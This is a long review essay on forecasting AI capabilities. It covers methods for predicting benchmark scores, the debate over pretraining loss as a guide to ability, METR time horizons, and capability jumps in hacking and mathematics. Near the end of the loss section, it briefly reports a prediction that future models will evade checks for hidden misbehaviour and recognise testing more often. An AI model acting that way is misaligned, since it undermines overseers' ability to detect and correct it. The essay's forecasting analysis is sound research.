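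Given the first fifth of an unfamiliar run, the network predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 points for S-curves, even though the S-curves were given the true later losses. The network also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on one that mixes transformer layers with recurrent ones. Its margins of error were fairly accurate, as its 80 per cent ranges contained 77.6 per cent of the results. It correctly picked which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for the S-curves. About 90 per cent of the improvement in error came from using the history of scores instead of a fixed formula.

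These forecasts extend at most fivefold in compute, and a developer has to complete the first fifth of the run to get them. All the tests were classification tasks, so it's unclear how well the network would predict scores on tasks that require written answers.

A test score records only whether the final answer was right. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) get more information by comparing a model's predictions at each token of an expert-written solution with the token the expert wrote. One of their measures is how often the expert's token is among the model's five most probable. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to many of the right steps, so these measures can improve well before the score does.

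A trial of the new measure used OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public copies saved throughout training. The forecast used the first 80,000 training steps to predict the model's scores at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much compute. The average error over ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. The new measure was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and its main advantage was avoiding large errors. Its worst error was 6.9 points, while the forecasts from loss and compute were each off by about 13 points on at least one test.

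All of this comes from a single run of a single model, and Patel and colleagues say they don't know whether the same curves hold between models of different sizes. They did use small models to help choose the training data for a larger one, ranking 25 collections of text by how well a 1-billion-parameter model would score after training on each. Models with 4 million parameters, which used about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute, picked the better of two collections more than 85 per cent of the time. Ranking the collections by the small models' test scores instead took about 10,000 times as much compute to do equally well. Picking the better option is easier than predicting its exact score, and is enough for many of a developer's decisions.

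### Abilities that every small model lacks

If every existing model scores no better than guessing, the scores show no trend to extend. One option is to sample so many answers that a weak model occasionally succeeds, but this takes a lot of compute when successes are rare. Two newer methods make the task easier for small models, and the results are then used to predict scores without that help.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, help the models by training them on examples of the task. This makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples shift it to weaker models still. Their method has four steps:

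1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in pretraining, and train them further on different numbers of examples.
2. For each number of examples D, fit a line that stays flat until the pretraining loss falls to some value E and then rises.
3. Fit a formula for how E changes with the number of examples, E = k(log D)^α + c, where k, α and c are constants.
4. Extend the formula down to the few examples that a user would put in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model without the extra training should start to succeed.

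The method predicted loss to within 0.1 of the true value, and often much closer, on MMLU, GSM8K, a test of common sense and a test of grammar. An error of 0.1 can still matter, because in the original Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 2.6 times as many parameters to lower its loss from 2.2 to 2.1.

In some cases, Snell and colleagues could predict the point at which an ability appears using only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. They already had larger models that showed the true value, so these predictions were reconstructions rather than advance forecasts. The method is also less informative about how high a score will go than about where it starts to rise.

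A second approach, used in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), is to give the models hints. The model saw either the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that had the solution influenced each token the weaker model chose. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that almost never succeeded alone.

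They then fitted one S-curve to a weighted sum of the hint level and the logarithm of compute. In this fit, a given increase in the hint level raises the score as much as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. Suppose that seeing another fifth of the solution helps as much as ten times the compute. A model trained with 10²⁰ operations that sees three fifths of the solution should then score about the same as a model trained with 10²³ operations that sees none. The developer can measure the first score today and use it to predict the second.

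The main test used Delphi, a series of open models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Without hints, every model below 10²² operations solved at most 2 per cent of GSM8K. With help from the stronger model, a curve fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ operations predicted the largest model's score of 25.9 per cent to within 3 points, a thousandfold extrapolation. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

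Over Delphi and four families of chat and reasoning models, the median prediction error on GSM8K and two much harder tests was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without. This gap somewhat exaggerates the advantage of hints, because an ordinary curve fitted to scores near zero can predict almost any score for a larger model. In one case it predicted nearly 100 per cent for a model that scored 12 per cent. The 4.3-point error is more informative than the comparison, and that accuracy would be useful for most planning.

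The Delphi result also depended on repeated runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged three runs with different random seeds at every size except the largest. With a single run at each size, the average error over all their Delphi forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Hints also require a correct solution to every problem, so this method can't forecast when a model will solve a problem that no one has solved. The researchers suggest extending it to long agent tasks by replaying part of a successful attempt, but haven't tested this.

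### How small the experiments can be

Earlier reviews had concluded that scaling laws based on models with fewer than 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the main cause was poor tuning. Developers must choose settings for each training run, such as the learning rate, and small models are very sensitive to them. When the researchers tried random settings, 7.9 per cent came close to the best loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent for one with 134 million.

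They trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and looked for a scaling law in the loss. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found none. A rough law appeared with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256. Training this many small models takes relatively little compute, because one run of a 1-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters.

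The law successfully predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters, about eight times the largest size used in the fit, or roughly 60 times the compute if the training text grows in proportion. For larger models, small differences between samples of runs produced very different forecasts, mainly because they implied different values for the irreducible loss. In a comparison of two transformer designs, the design predicted to have the lower loss at large scale depended on whether the researchers assumed that both had the same irreducible loss. These are forecasts of loss, so forecasts of test scores would also include the error from predicting scores from loss.

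### When a forecast made before training deserves trust

The table compares how far each method looked ahead in its main test and whether the models it predicted were new.

| Study | Furthest forecast, in compute | Error | Were the predicted models new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average | No, the team held back its own larger runs |
| Ruan and colleagues | About 430 times, using the new model's other scores | Much lower than from compute alone | Yes, 20 models released after the formulas |
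| Snell and colleagues | Up to 4 times | Within 0.1 in loss | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | None beyond the fitted range | 2.2 points in the share of models below the curve | Later releases, checked in hindsight |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | 5 times, within a run | 2.0 points on average | No, but the runs were unfamiliar to the network |
| Patel and colleagues | 18 times, within a run | 2.4 points on average | No |
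| Van Adrichem and colleagues | 1,000 times | Within 3 points | No |

None of these studies published a predicted score before the model was trained. OpenAI came closer when it registered its forecast of GPT-4's coding performance before training ended. A researcher who already knows the scores can try several formulas and report the one that fits best, even without meaning to, so the errors in the table are probably lower than a developer should expect in practice.

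With that caution, a forecast for up to about ten times the compute is fairly credible if the developer changes only the scale and the smaller models already score well above guessing. The hinted forecast suggests that much longer extrapolation is possible, but its thousandfold result so far comes from one test and one series of models. Forecasts that ignore planned changes to the data or to later training deserve little trust, however well the curve fits, as the shift in mathematics scores showed. A forecast for a single multiple-choice test is also less reliable than one for an average over many tests.

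Developers can test a forecasting method on their own models before relying on it. A company that has models trained with up to 10²³ operations and plans one with 10²⁵ could set aside its results above 10²¹ operations and try to predict the 10²³ model's score from the rest. If the forecast is far off, the company has no reason to trust the same method over the next hundredfold increase. A success is weaker evidence, because the trend could still change between 10²³ and 10²⁵.

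## Whether pretraining loss tells what a model can do

Many methods for forecasting a model's scores begin by forecasting its loss. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki argued that loss is itself the best guide to a model's intelligence. He published the loss values of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 as part of a proposal that companies agree on shared limits to development. Anthropic answered twelve days later with its own loss curve and evidence that models with equal loss can differ greatly in ability. Companies rarely release such figures, so the exchange was an unusual chance to check the claim on leading models.

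### OpenAI's argument for loss

A program that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. A token that the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A million tokens of code would therefore shrink to about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99 (1.43 bits per token) and 137 kilobytes at a loss of 0.76 (1.10 bits per token). Pachocki thinks the techniques developers add after pretraining mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large body of text. He also thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression.

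Good prediction might require understanding, but a model can gain an important ability with almost no change in its average loss. Suppose a file contains a function that checks for leap years, and a test further down calls it with the year 1900. A model that has learned only what code usually looks like might give "true" and "false" a probability of 0.5 each. A model that can follow the function will predict "false" with near certainty, which cuts its loss on that token from 0.69 to almost nothing. But most tokens in a file, such as brackets and familiar names, need no such reasoning. If the skill matters for one token in a thousand, learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.0007.

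According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked its models' loss since at least 2019 and, since GPT-3.5, has measured it on code from its private codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. Weights & Biases reports that the GPT-4.5 team already preferred such a test to public benchmarks, because benchmark questions, or close variants of them, often appear in training data.

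overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code and GPT-4 about 0.91. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. These values are averages per token, so small differences multiply over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

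### The break in 2026

METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), appeared two days after OpenAI's figures. It plots the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fits two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Other ways of fitting the trend put the recent fall at four to ten times the earlier rate, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

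If the old line had continued from February to November 2026, loss would have fallen by less than 0.02. On the new line it fell by about 0.12. At the new rate, a developer with a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months and 0.68 in about six, compared with 2.7 and 3.6 years at the old rate. So even if certain abilities reliably appeared at a given loss, it would have been very hard at the end of 2025 to predict when they would arrive.

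Scaling laws relate loss to compute, but the chart plots loss against dates, so the break doesn't mean that a scaling law failed. Raschka asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show whether the models had left their earlier curve or moved along it faster. As a rough illustration, suppose that loss on code fell with compute C as C^−0.05, with no floor. Getting from 0.90 to 0.76 would then take about 29 times as much compute, better methods with the same effect, or a mixture of the two.

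Better methods probably account for a good part of the recent fall. Pachocki thinks a similar series of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, which suggests that he attributes the fall to such advances. Anthropic has provided firmer evidence. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. That is under a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, and far less than outsiders had assumed.

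OpenAI's choice of which models to release also made the break sharper. thezvi observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 reached a loss of about 0.876 in February 2025, but OpenAI then went back to releasing models with higher losses and returned to about that level only in 2026, with GPT-5.5. About a sixth of the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 had therefore already happened with GPT-4.5.

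### Doubts about the curve

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one usually needs fewer tokens for the same text. If it needed 10 per cent fewer for OpenAI's test code, a model that predicted the code equally well would have a loss per token of 1.00 instead of 0.90. According to thezvi, some readers worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. An uncorrected change would hide progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the break. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had later switched to a tokenizer that needs more tokens.

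Differences between companies' tokenizers are a bigger problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers their loss per token and makes them look better at prediction than they are.

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small, but this is less of a problem because every model predicted the same code. If that code is unusually easy, the whole curve shifts down, but the differences between models stay much the same.

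A more important limitation is that the test contains only code. Ord also objected that developers have focused more on code when training recent models. If a company doubles the share of code in its training text, its model's loss on code will fall even if the model gets no better at anything else. The best evidence against this worry is from Ivanov (2026). *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the loss of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and the main result was much the same whichever set was used. This supports using code as a stand-in for text in general, but it can't show whether OpenAI changed its own training mixture in 2026. To find out, someone would have to run OpenAI's 13 models on other kinds of text.

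Anthropic tested on its own codebase, so its curve is a partial check on OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A quirk of OpenAI's test set could not have affected Anthropic's results, so the acceleration is probably real to some extent, although both companies may have been training on more code.

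### Models with equal loss and unequal abilities

Anthropic's reply came from Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now the company's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL.

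Loss and ability can improve together. A published loss curve for Anthropic's models runs from Claude 1, in 2023, to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

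But Kaplan's main evidence is about older models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The last column gives scores from an earlier edition of Epoch AI's own index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
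| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 141 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 144 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 136 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss changed by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet having nearly the same loss but scoring 130, 133 and 140.

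The reasoning models got their higher scores from RL and long chains of thought, neither of which changes the base model's loss. We can estimate roughly how much each contributed from Epoch AI's data. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic calls 3.6, scored 133.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 136.2 without a chain of thought and 139.2 with one of up to 64,000 tokens. So about half of the improvement appeared only when the model could write a long chain of thought.

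Lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers even without RL. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models may not have the lower perplexity. For example, suppose two models answer ten questions with two options each, always picking the option they give the higher probability. The first gives the right option a probability of 0.51 on all ten questions, so it answers them all correctly, with a loss of 0.67. The second gives the right option 0.99 on eight questions and 0.40 on the other two, so it gets two wrong, but its loss is only 0.19.

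### How the capability index works

The comparison is only as good as the capability scores. The ECI comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. As hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains, the method puts models and benchmarks on a single scale and can estimate a model's position from whichever benchmarks it has taken. Epoch AI fits this formula to all the results at once:

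score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, the number published in the index. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent. The slope, α_b, is high if the benchmark's questions are similarly hard, because scores then rise quickly once a model is good enough to answer them. The edition used in the table above drew on 1,123 results from 147 models and 39 benchmarks.

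Scores on a set of practice problems for the AIME mathematics competition show what the points mean. With a difficulty of 138.5 and a slope of 0.3, the formula gives GPT-4o 6 per cent, GPT-4.5 35 per cent and o3 85 per cent. Their actual scores were 6, 38 and 84 per cent. The gap in points between GPT-4.5 and o3 therefore corresponds to a large difference in performance, at least in mathematics.

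The index depends on which benchmarks go into it, and many of them have answers that a computer can check, the kind of problem RL trains models on. Tests of factual knowledge or writing might put GPT-4.5 closer to o3, or ahead of it. Anthropic's version is also hard for outsiders to examine. According to hugobowne's companion page on Epoch AI, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores shouldn't be compared directly with the public ones. Still, the two versions rank the four OpenAI models in the same order, so Kaplan's point doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests.

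The same figures also partly support Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without a long chain of thought, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's scale. Loss appears to be a misleading guide to capability unless the models' later training is similar. This fits what Du and colleagues found for base models trained on the same data.

### How fast ability rises at a fixed loss

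Kaplan's examples show that ability can rise while loss stays the same, but they don't show how fast this usually happens. Ivanov estimated the rate from 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss on text from after its training data ended, which it could not have seen, and adjusted for differences in tokenizers. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a finished model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss.

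The formula fitted closely, with an R² of 0.90. It predicts that if two models have the same loss but were released a year apart, the later one will score 6.9 points higher (95 per cent range 4.8 to 9.0). On the AIME practice problems, a gain of that size would raise a model's score from 35 per cent to about 81 per cent. The best open-weight models as a group were gaining 13.3 points a year, so ability at a fixed loss was rising 52 per cent as fast (range 35 to 75 per cent).

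If the result carried over to leading closed models, holding loss constant would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially if companies that could no longer lower their loss put all their effort into other methods. Release date in his analysis is also a proxy for everything besides loss that changed over those 18 months, including better RL and longer chains of thought, but perhaps also training on the answers of stronger models or on problems that resemble the benchmarks.

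The 52 per cent is unlikely to be constant in any case. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while Epoch AI's scores rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, which came out during that period. Almost all of OpenAI's progress over those nearly three years took place at a roughly fixed loss, so someone relying on the loss curve would have concluded that the company had stalled.

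### Why the capability scores show no break

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend at that time. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a fall of 0.028 in loss accompanied a rise of about 7 points on the ECI. At that ratio, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 41 points a year, but Ivanov cites a frontier trend of only 16.6. Two models give only a rough estimate of the ratio, but a more careful estimate would have to be very different to remove the discrepancy.

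On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. They think models differ in both their loss and how effectively they use additional output tokens. A model that uses extra tokens well can work through a problem at length, check its work and recover from mistakes. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so their scores reflect both loss and the use of extra tokens, and the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

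In an invented example of how the sum could stay smooth, a company's models gain 2 points from lower loss and 14 from better use of long answers in 2024, then 10 and 6 in 2026. The total is 16 points in both years, although the gain from loss has grown fivefold. This fits what happened in 2024. OpenAI's ECI scores began rising faster when reasoning models arrived, as the blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, while its loss stayed almost flat.

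The explanation works only if gains from long answers slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up. A shift of compute and staff from RL to pretraining could have caused both, but nobody has shown that OpenAI made such a shift. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If the hypothesis is right, scores for models answering without a chain of thought should jump in early 2026. If those scores don't jump either, the fall in loss probably reflected a smaller gain in ability than it seemed to, perhaps because much of the fall was specific to code.

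### Whether a loss value can announce a new ability

Yudkowsky complained about OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Taken literally, this is too strong, because OpenAI forecast most of GPT-4's results on a programming test before its training ended, and researchers have since predicted other scores from loss, at least in hindsight. But these were scores on known tests that smaller models could already partly do. For abilities that no earlier model had, the evidence supports him. Pachocki connected a loss of 0.76 with new mathematics only after the mathematics had appeared. He writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be," about the abilities to come between 0.70 and 0.68, and adds that developers may not be testing for them yet.

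It isn't clear that 0.76 was a threshold. By the time OpenAI's base models reached that loss, the company had also spent more than a year improving RL and long chains of thought, and any of the three could have been the last improvement needed. RL and longer answers moved scores by 22 points at a loss of about 0.90. A model at 0.80 might have produced the same mathematics with more of both, and a model at 0.76 might have produced none with less. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same later training to base models with different losses and see which could solve the problems. Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 doesn't answer this question, because it came from base models without RL.

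Kaplan says that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A very low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, or could become so with ordinary later training, but a high loss is weak evidence that it isn't. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable in every other way. Less extreme changes can have a similar effect. According to oaoage, Kaplan warns that companies could alter the measured loss by changing how they set up training or format the test. He also expects a limit on loss to push them towards more RL, which would weaken the connection between loss and ability that the limit depends on.

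Loss is therefore more useful to forecasters as a warning than as reassurance. A sudden fall like the one in 2026 is a good reason to test new models more widely, even though testers can't learn from it what to look for. Pachocki's forecast is more specific on one point. In the same range of 0.70 to 0.68, he expects the main methods of checking models for hidden misbehaviour to work less well, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested. Developers can already measure both, so this prediction is much easier to disprove than one about unspecified transformative abilities.

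## Whether capability over time has moved smoothly or in jumps

OpenAI's pretraining loss broke from its trend in early 2026, while the main capability indexes stayed on trend. Capabilities may still have jumped at other times or in particular fields. People disagree about this partly because they define a jump differently and because few tests can measure both old and new models.

### Counting a jump in years

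The usual definition of a jump comes from AI Impacts, a research group that searched the history of technology for abrupt progress. For each measure, such as the energy an explosive releases per kilogram, the group extended the earlier trend to estimate when it would have reached the new record. A record that arrived forty years early counted as a forty-year jump. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, including the first nuclear weapons, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. Because the group was looking for jumps, the count doesn't show how common they are in technology as a whole.

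For AI, the same calculation usually gives a figure in months. Suppose the best score on an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and a model released two months after the previous record holder scores 10 points higher. At that rate, a 10-point gain would have taken eight months, so the model is six months ahead of the trend.

Whether capability has moved smoothly or in jumps depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the best models can do one-hour tasks in one year, two-hour tasks the next and four-hour tasks the year after. If we expect the last increase of two hours to repeat, we would predict six-hour tasks next, but if we expect another doubling, we would predict eight-hour tasks. A result of eight hours would then be a jump to a year ahead of the linear trend, but exactly on the doubling trend.

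### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, which evaluates AI models, uses its time horizon to follow progress over many years on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes three people one, two and four hours counts as two hours long.
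3. A model with suitable tools attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the model should succeed half the time.
5. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a trend.

The success curve is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic axis:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

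Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h were two hours and b were 1, the model would succeed on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would therefore be half an hour.

A two-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, and agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than people do. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

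### Two doubling times

METR's time horizons lie fairly close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so they have been doubling at a roughly steady rate. The line is steeper when it starts later. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling about every seven months) and about tenfold a year since (doubling about every three and a half months).

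The difference matters a great deal for forecasts. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 31 times as long, or about five doublings. The table shows when the trend would reach a horizon of a working month, starting from Opus 4.5 or from Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours.

| Starting point | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
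|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | October 2028 | May 2027 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | April 2028 | March 2027 |

The starting point is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The ends of that range are 3.6 doublings apart, which adds more than a year of uncertainty at the fast rate and about two years at the slow one.

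*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of compute. A developer that spends 5 per cent of its compute on RL can increase that amount at most 20-fold without buying more chips. After that, its RL compute can grow only as fast as its total compute.

Changing the tasks also changes the trend. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and revised or removed some of the old ones. The estimated horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. These changes cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, though METR had also tested fewer models on the new collection. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites an analysis by Alexander Barry, who found that different reasonable formulas for the curve also gave substantially different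 horizons. A small bend in METR's chart is therefore weak evidence that progress has changed speed.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

A test can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails often enough. By early 2026 the best models were succeeding on most of METR's tasks, so the horizon estimates depended on a few very long ones. The expanded collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

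Longer tasks are expensive to make. Timing three people on a one-month task takes about 500 hours of skilled work for a single data point, and some of the people may fail. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post about this problem, says that several researcher-years went into an incomplete set of human times for the existing tasks. The commenter expects the cost to grow exponentially while the results become less meaningful, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained. A month-long project normally involves other people and changing goals.

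On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. It also added open-ended tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on these. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

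These results suggest that the time horizon describes progress only on work that a computer can check. Judging a research proposal takes an expert's time, so skill at writing them is hard to train and to measure. If progress on such tasks suddenly sped up, evaluators would probably take longer to notice.

### Tests for a change of speed

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't depend on any one set of tasks. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the index can continue after the old one becomes too easy. On a given benchmark, each extra point on the index multiplies a model's odds of success by a fixed factor. If the benchmark has a slope of 0.3, ten more points multiply the odds by about 20, enough to raise the success rate from 50 to 95 per cent. Steady progress on the index therefore means these odds grow by the same factor each year.

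Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had been steady on this index and three other measures: METR's time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers compared eight formulas, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each formula to the data up to some point, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another result and repeated the test. This method favours formulas that forecast well over those that only fit past data.

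Progress had clearly accelerated on the first three measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump to a higher level, then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not say how fast growth was or whether it would keep accelerating. The result held whether the researchers counted only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases, and when they corrected for more frequent releases.

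On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this test and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused reinforcement learning on such conditions. So the acceleration on the other three measures may partly reflect what companies chose to train for. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little data to detect a real acceleration.

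### Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

The clearest candidate for a jump by a single model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic, engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way to take over a program remotely and had a working attack the next morning. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review from June 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but its gain in finding them was less clear.

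A jump of seven months' progress is tiny compared with the jumps of a century's progress in AI Impacts' study, but AI trends are much steeper. An ability that doubles every three and a half months would grow fourfold in seven months. For people who defend software, such a jump means that attackers could get an ability seven months earlier than the trend suggested.

The number of known software flaws rose sharply in 2026. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, went from 6 to 39 by early August. These figures can't show how much any one model contributed, because companies were also spending far more on the search. Most of the new cURL flaws were of low severity, and attackers exploited relatively few of the newly found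 flaws overall. In the first half of 2026 the number of known flaws grew by 45 per cent compared with the previous six months, while the number attackers were known to have used grew by 10 per cent.

### Open problems in mathematics

A much larger jump appears in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months during a wave of AI results, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any single year before that was four.

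Fewer than 32 solutions appeared in those 34 years. At that rate, 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years. They took six months, so the jump equals more than 33 years of progress at the earlier rate, which is large even by the standards AI Impacts used for the history of technology.

The models' mathematical ability may have jumped much less than the number of famous open problems they solved. Mathematicians have tried and failed to solve these problems, so many of them may be just beyond what people can do. Suppose they all have a difficulty of 160 on a scale like Epoch AI's, with a slope of 0.3. A model at 145 would solve about 1 per cent of them, and one at 165 about 82 per cent. Models improving at a steady 15 points a year would go from 145 to 165 in 16 months. A proof also counts only if it is complete, like an answer under exact-match scoring, so the number of solved problems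 rises more abruptly than the underlying ability.

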